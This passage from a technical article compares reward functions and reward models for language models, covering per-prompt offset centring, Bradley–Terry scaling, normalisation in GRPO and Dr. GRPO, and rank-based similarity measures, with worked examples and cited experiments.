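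The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried the standard sampling formula, unbiased averages and a regression that fills in missing rewards, and SRRD beat EPIC and DARD with all three. In the task of identifying agents from their rewards, SRRD averaged 74% accuracy over the 28 combinations, compared with 70% for EPIC and 67% for a plain correlation with no canonicalisation. SRRD's drawback is that, with two batches of 1,000 samples, it needs about a billion operations, as does DARD, while EPIC needs about a million.

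### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that the training loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the loss. Each prompt's scores therefore have their own arbitrary offset.

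This offset is a form of potential shaping. If we treat the prompt as the start state and the response as an action that ends the episode, then adding c(x) to every score for prompt x is shaping with a potential of −c(x) at the prompt and zero at the end. VAL removes the offset by subtracting the average score of a fixed policy's responses to the prompt. We should centre each prompt separately, because subtracting a single mean across all prompts would leave the offsets in place, and they could then dominate the divisor.

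Centring is right when the language model has to answer whatever prompt it gets, but it can be wrong when a program uses the scores to choose among responses to different prompts, for example to select training data. Suppose four responses to an easy prompt all score 4, and four responses to a hard prompt score 2, 0, 0 and 0. After centring, the best response to the hard prompt scores 1.5 and every response to the easy prompt scores 0, so the program picks a response that originally scored 2 over responses that scored 4.

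Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a set of responses that people have rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. With raw scores from six open reward models, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then centred each prompt by subtracting the average score of 12 separately generated responses:

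| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 50% | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 38% | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse after centring, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. So the offsets contain useful information, even in models whose training doesn't constrain them. Using the same network to score every prompt may be enough to make the scores roughly comparable across prompts.

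Surprisingly, the models trained on pairs lose the most. One possible reason is that after centring, selection depends only on the gaps within each prompt. These gaps are in rating points for a model trained on ratings, but reflect the degree of agreement between people for a model trained on pairs. With three models of each type, the difference could also be due to chance.

### What division discards

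In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability is 88% for a gap of 2 and 62% for a gap of 0.5. Dividing all scores by 4 turns the first prediction into the second without changing any ranking. A normalised distance between the original and divided scores is zero, although only one of them can predict people's choices correctly. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. If people really do prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, the average loss is 0.37 for a gap of 2 and 0.53 for a gap of 0.5.

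The gap measures how reliably people agree, not how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a typing error, so the gap may be large even though little is at stake. If the labels in the training data always favour the same response, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the final scale depends partly on when training stops.

If a reward model has to predict choices, fitting its scale is better than dividing by a norm. We can choose the factor k for which kr best predicts a separate set of human comparisons. Two models scaled this way share a unit, so in both, a reward gap of 2 means an 88% predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-reward option. A norm is enough if we only want to know whether the models rank behaviours alike.

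The scale also matters in training. Developers often add a penalty, with some weight β, for moving away from the original language model. The best policy then depends only on r/β, so if the rewards are divided by 4, β must be too to keep the same best policy.

After centring, we can divide the rewards for all prompts by one number, such as the root mean square over all prompts and responses, or divide each prompt's rewards by their own number. Only a single divisor is sure to preserve the ranking of policies. Suppose two equally common prompts have five responses each, with rewards A for the first prompt and (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0, 0) for the second. One policy gives the best response to the first prompt and the worst to the second, for a total of 4 − 0.01 = 3.99 after centring. Another gives a bad response to the first and the best to the second, for −1 + 0.01 = −0.99. If we divide each prompt's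 rewards by their L2 norm, the totals become 0.19 and 0.48, so the second policy ranks higher because its advantage of 0.02 on the second prompt now outweighs its disadvantage of 5 on the first.

### Division within each prompt in GRPO

A common training method for language models nevertheless divides each prompt by its own scale. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model gives several responses to a prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

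advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

GRPO training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For a group of fixed size, the advantage is the centred reward after L2 normalisation, up to a constant. Developers can therefore ignore how scores compare between prompts, but this is a problem when that comparison matters. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* gives the example of paired prompts that the model should treat alike. GRPO normalises the two groups of responses separately and never compares them, so it can teach the model to answer the two prompts differently.

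In 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains the objection with a group of eight answers that splits 7 to 1. The group's standard deviation is small, so division enlarges its advantages more than those of an evenly split group.

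It doesn't follow that lopsided groups have the most influence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k))/G

The update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones. Its size is proportional to σ with division and to σ² without it. For groups of eight:

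| Correct answers | σ | Update with division, relative to an even split | Update without division, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 66% | 44% |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

So if the directions are equally long, an evenly split group still has the largest update, but division narrows the gap. Division also changes the goal of training from the average success rate p to, for large groups, the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which rises faster near 0 and 1. A small improvement on a question with a 5% success rate then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one with a 50% success rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, division raises extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%.

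Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the methods on school mathematics problems, using a language model with about a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the problems in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead is no larger than the difference between its two runs. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats the length of an answer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of division.

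If all answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is 0/0. The reward is flat on that sample, and the convention is to set the advantages to zero, so the group doesn't contribute to the update. For a question with success rate p, the probability of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of answers. With eight answers, this is under 1% at a success rate of 50% but 66% at a success rate of 5%, and it averages 44% on Big-Math. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards these groups and samples replacements. Larger groups also help, but a question with a 5% success rate needs 69 answers to come within 5% of the update that a very large group would give, compared with 11 for a question with a 50% success rate.

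Scores from a reward model are rarely exactly equal, so zero-variance groups mostly give way to nearly flat ones, whose noise the division enlarges.

With only two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the gap between their rewards. Rewards of 5 and 0 become advantages of 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 5.01 and 4.99. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this point and studies larger groups. In a numerical calculation for a case where responses earn a bonus for diversity, dividing by the standard deviation changed an answer's share of the model's final behaviour by up to 0.19. The shares in trained models with 9 billion parameters were within 0.01 of the calculated ones.

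### Comparing ranks instead of sizes

If we only care how two rewards order their inputs, we can compare ranks, which requires no divisor. The simplest measure is the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, which benchmarks such as RewardBench report. Kendall's rank correlation takes the number of pairs that two rewards order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways, and divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs that each reward doesn't tie. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation.

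A orders the actions in four pairs, B in seven and C in eight. B and C both agree with A on all four of its pairs, so the rank correlation with A is 4/√28 = 0.76 for B and 4/√32 = 0.71 for C. B is therefore closer to A, as it is under worst-case regret.

The agreement is partly luck, because ranks ignore how large the differences are. Changing B from (8, 0, 4, 4, 4) to (8, 0, 7, 7, 7) keeps the actions in the same order, so the rank correlation with A stays at 0.76, but worst-case regret rises from 0.50 to 0.875. Under the changed B, an agent that takes action one seven eighths of the time and action two otherwise can switch to action three without loss, but under A the switch loses seven eighths of the range. The L2 distance reflects the change, rising from 0.65 to 1.12.

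Ranks within prompts also don't capture the offsets between prompts. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models on HelpSteer with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without this target ordered more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

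We can recover some of the lost information by ranking mixtures of behaviours as well as single ones. Under B, action three is as good as a coin flip between actions one and two. Under the changed B it is clearly better, so this one comparison distinguishes the two rewards. A ranking of all possible mixtures would determine a reward up to shaping, redistribution and a positive factor. The trajectory alignment coefficient, a rank-based measure from 2025, can use this information because it compares how a person and a reward function rank distributions over trajectories, which can include mixtures.

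This requires more comparisons, because each one shows only whether action three is better or worse than a particular mixture of actions one and two. Finding where action three falls between them to within 1% takes about seven comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake, and each further action needs its own series.
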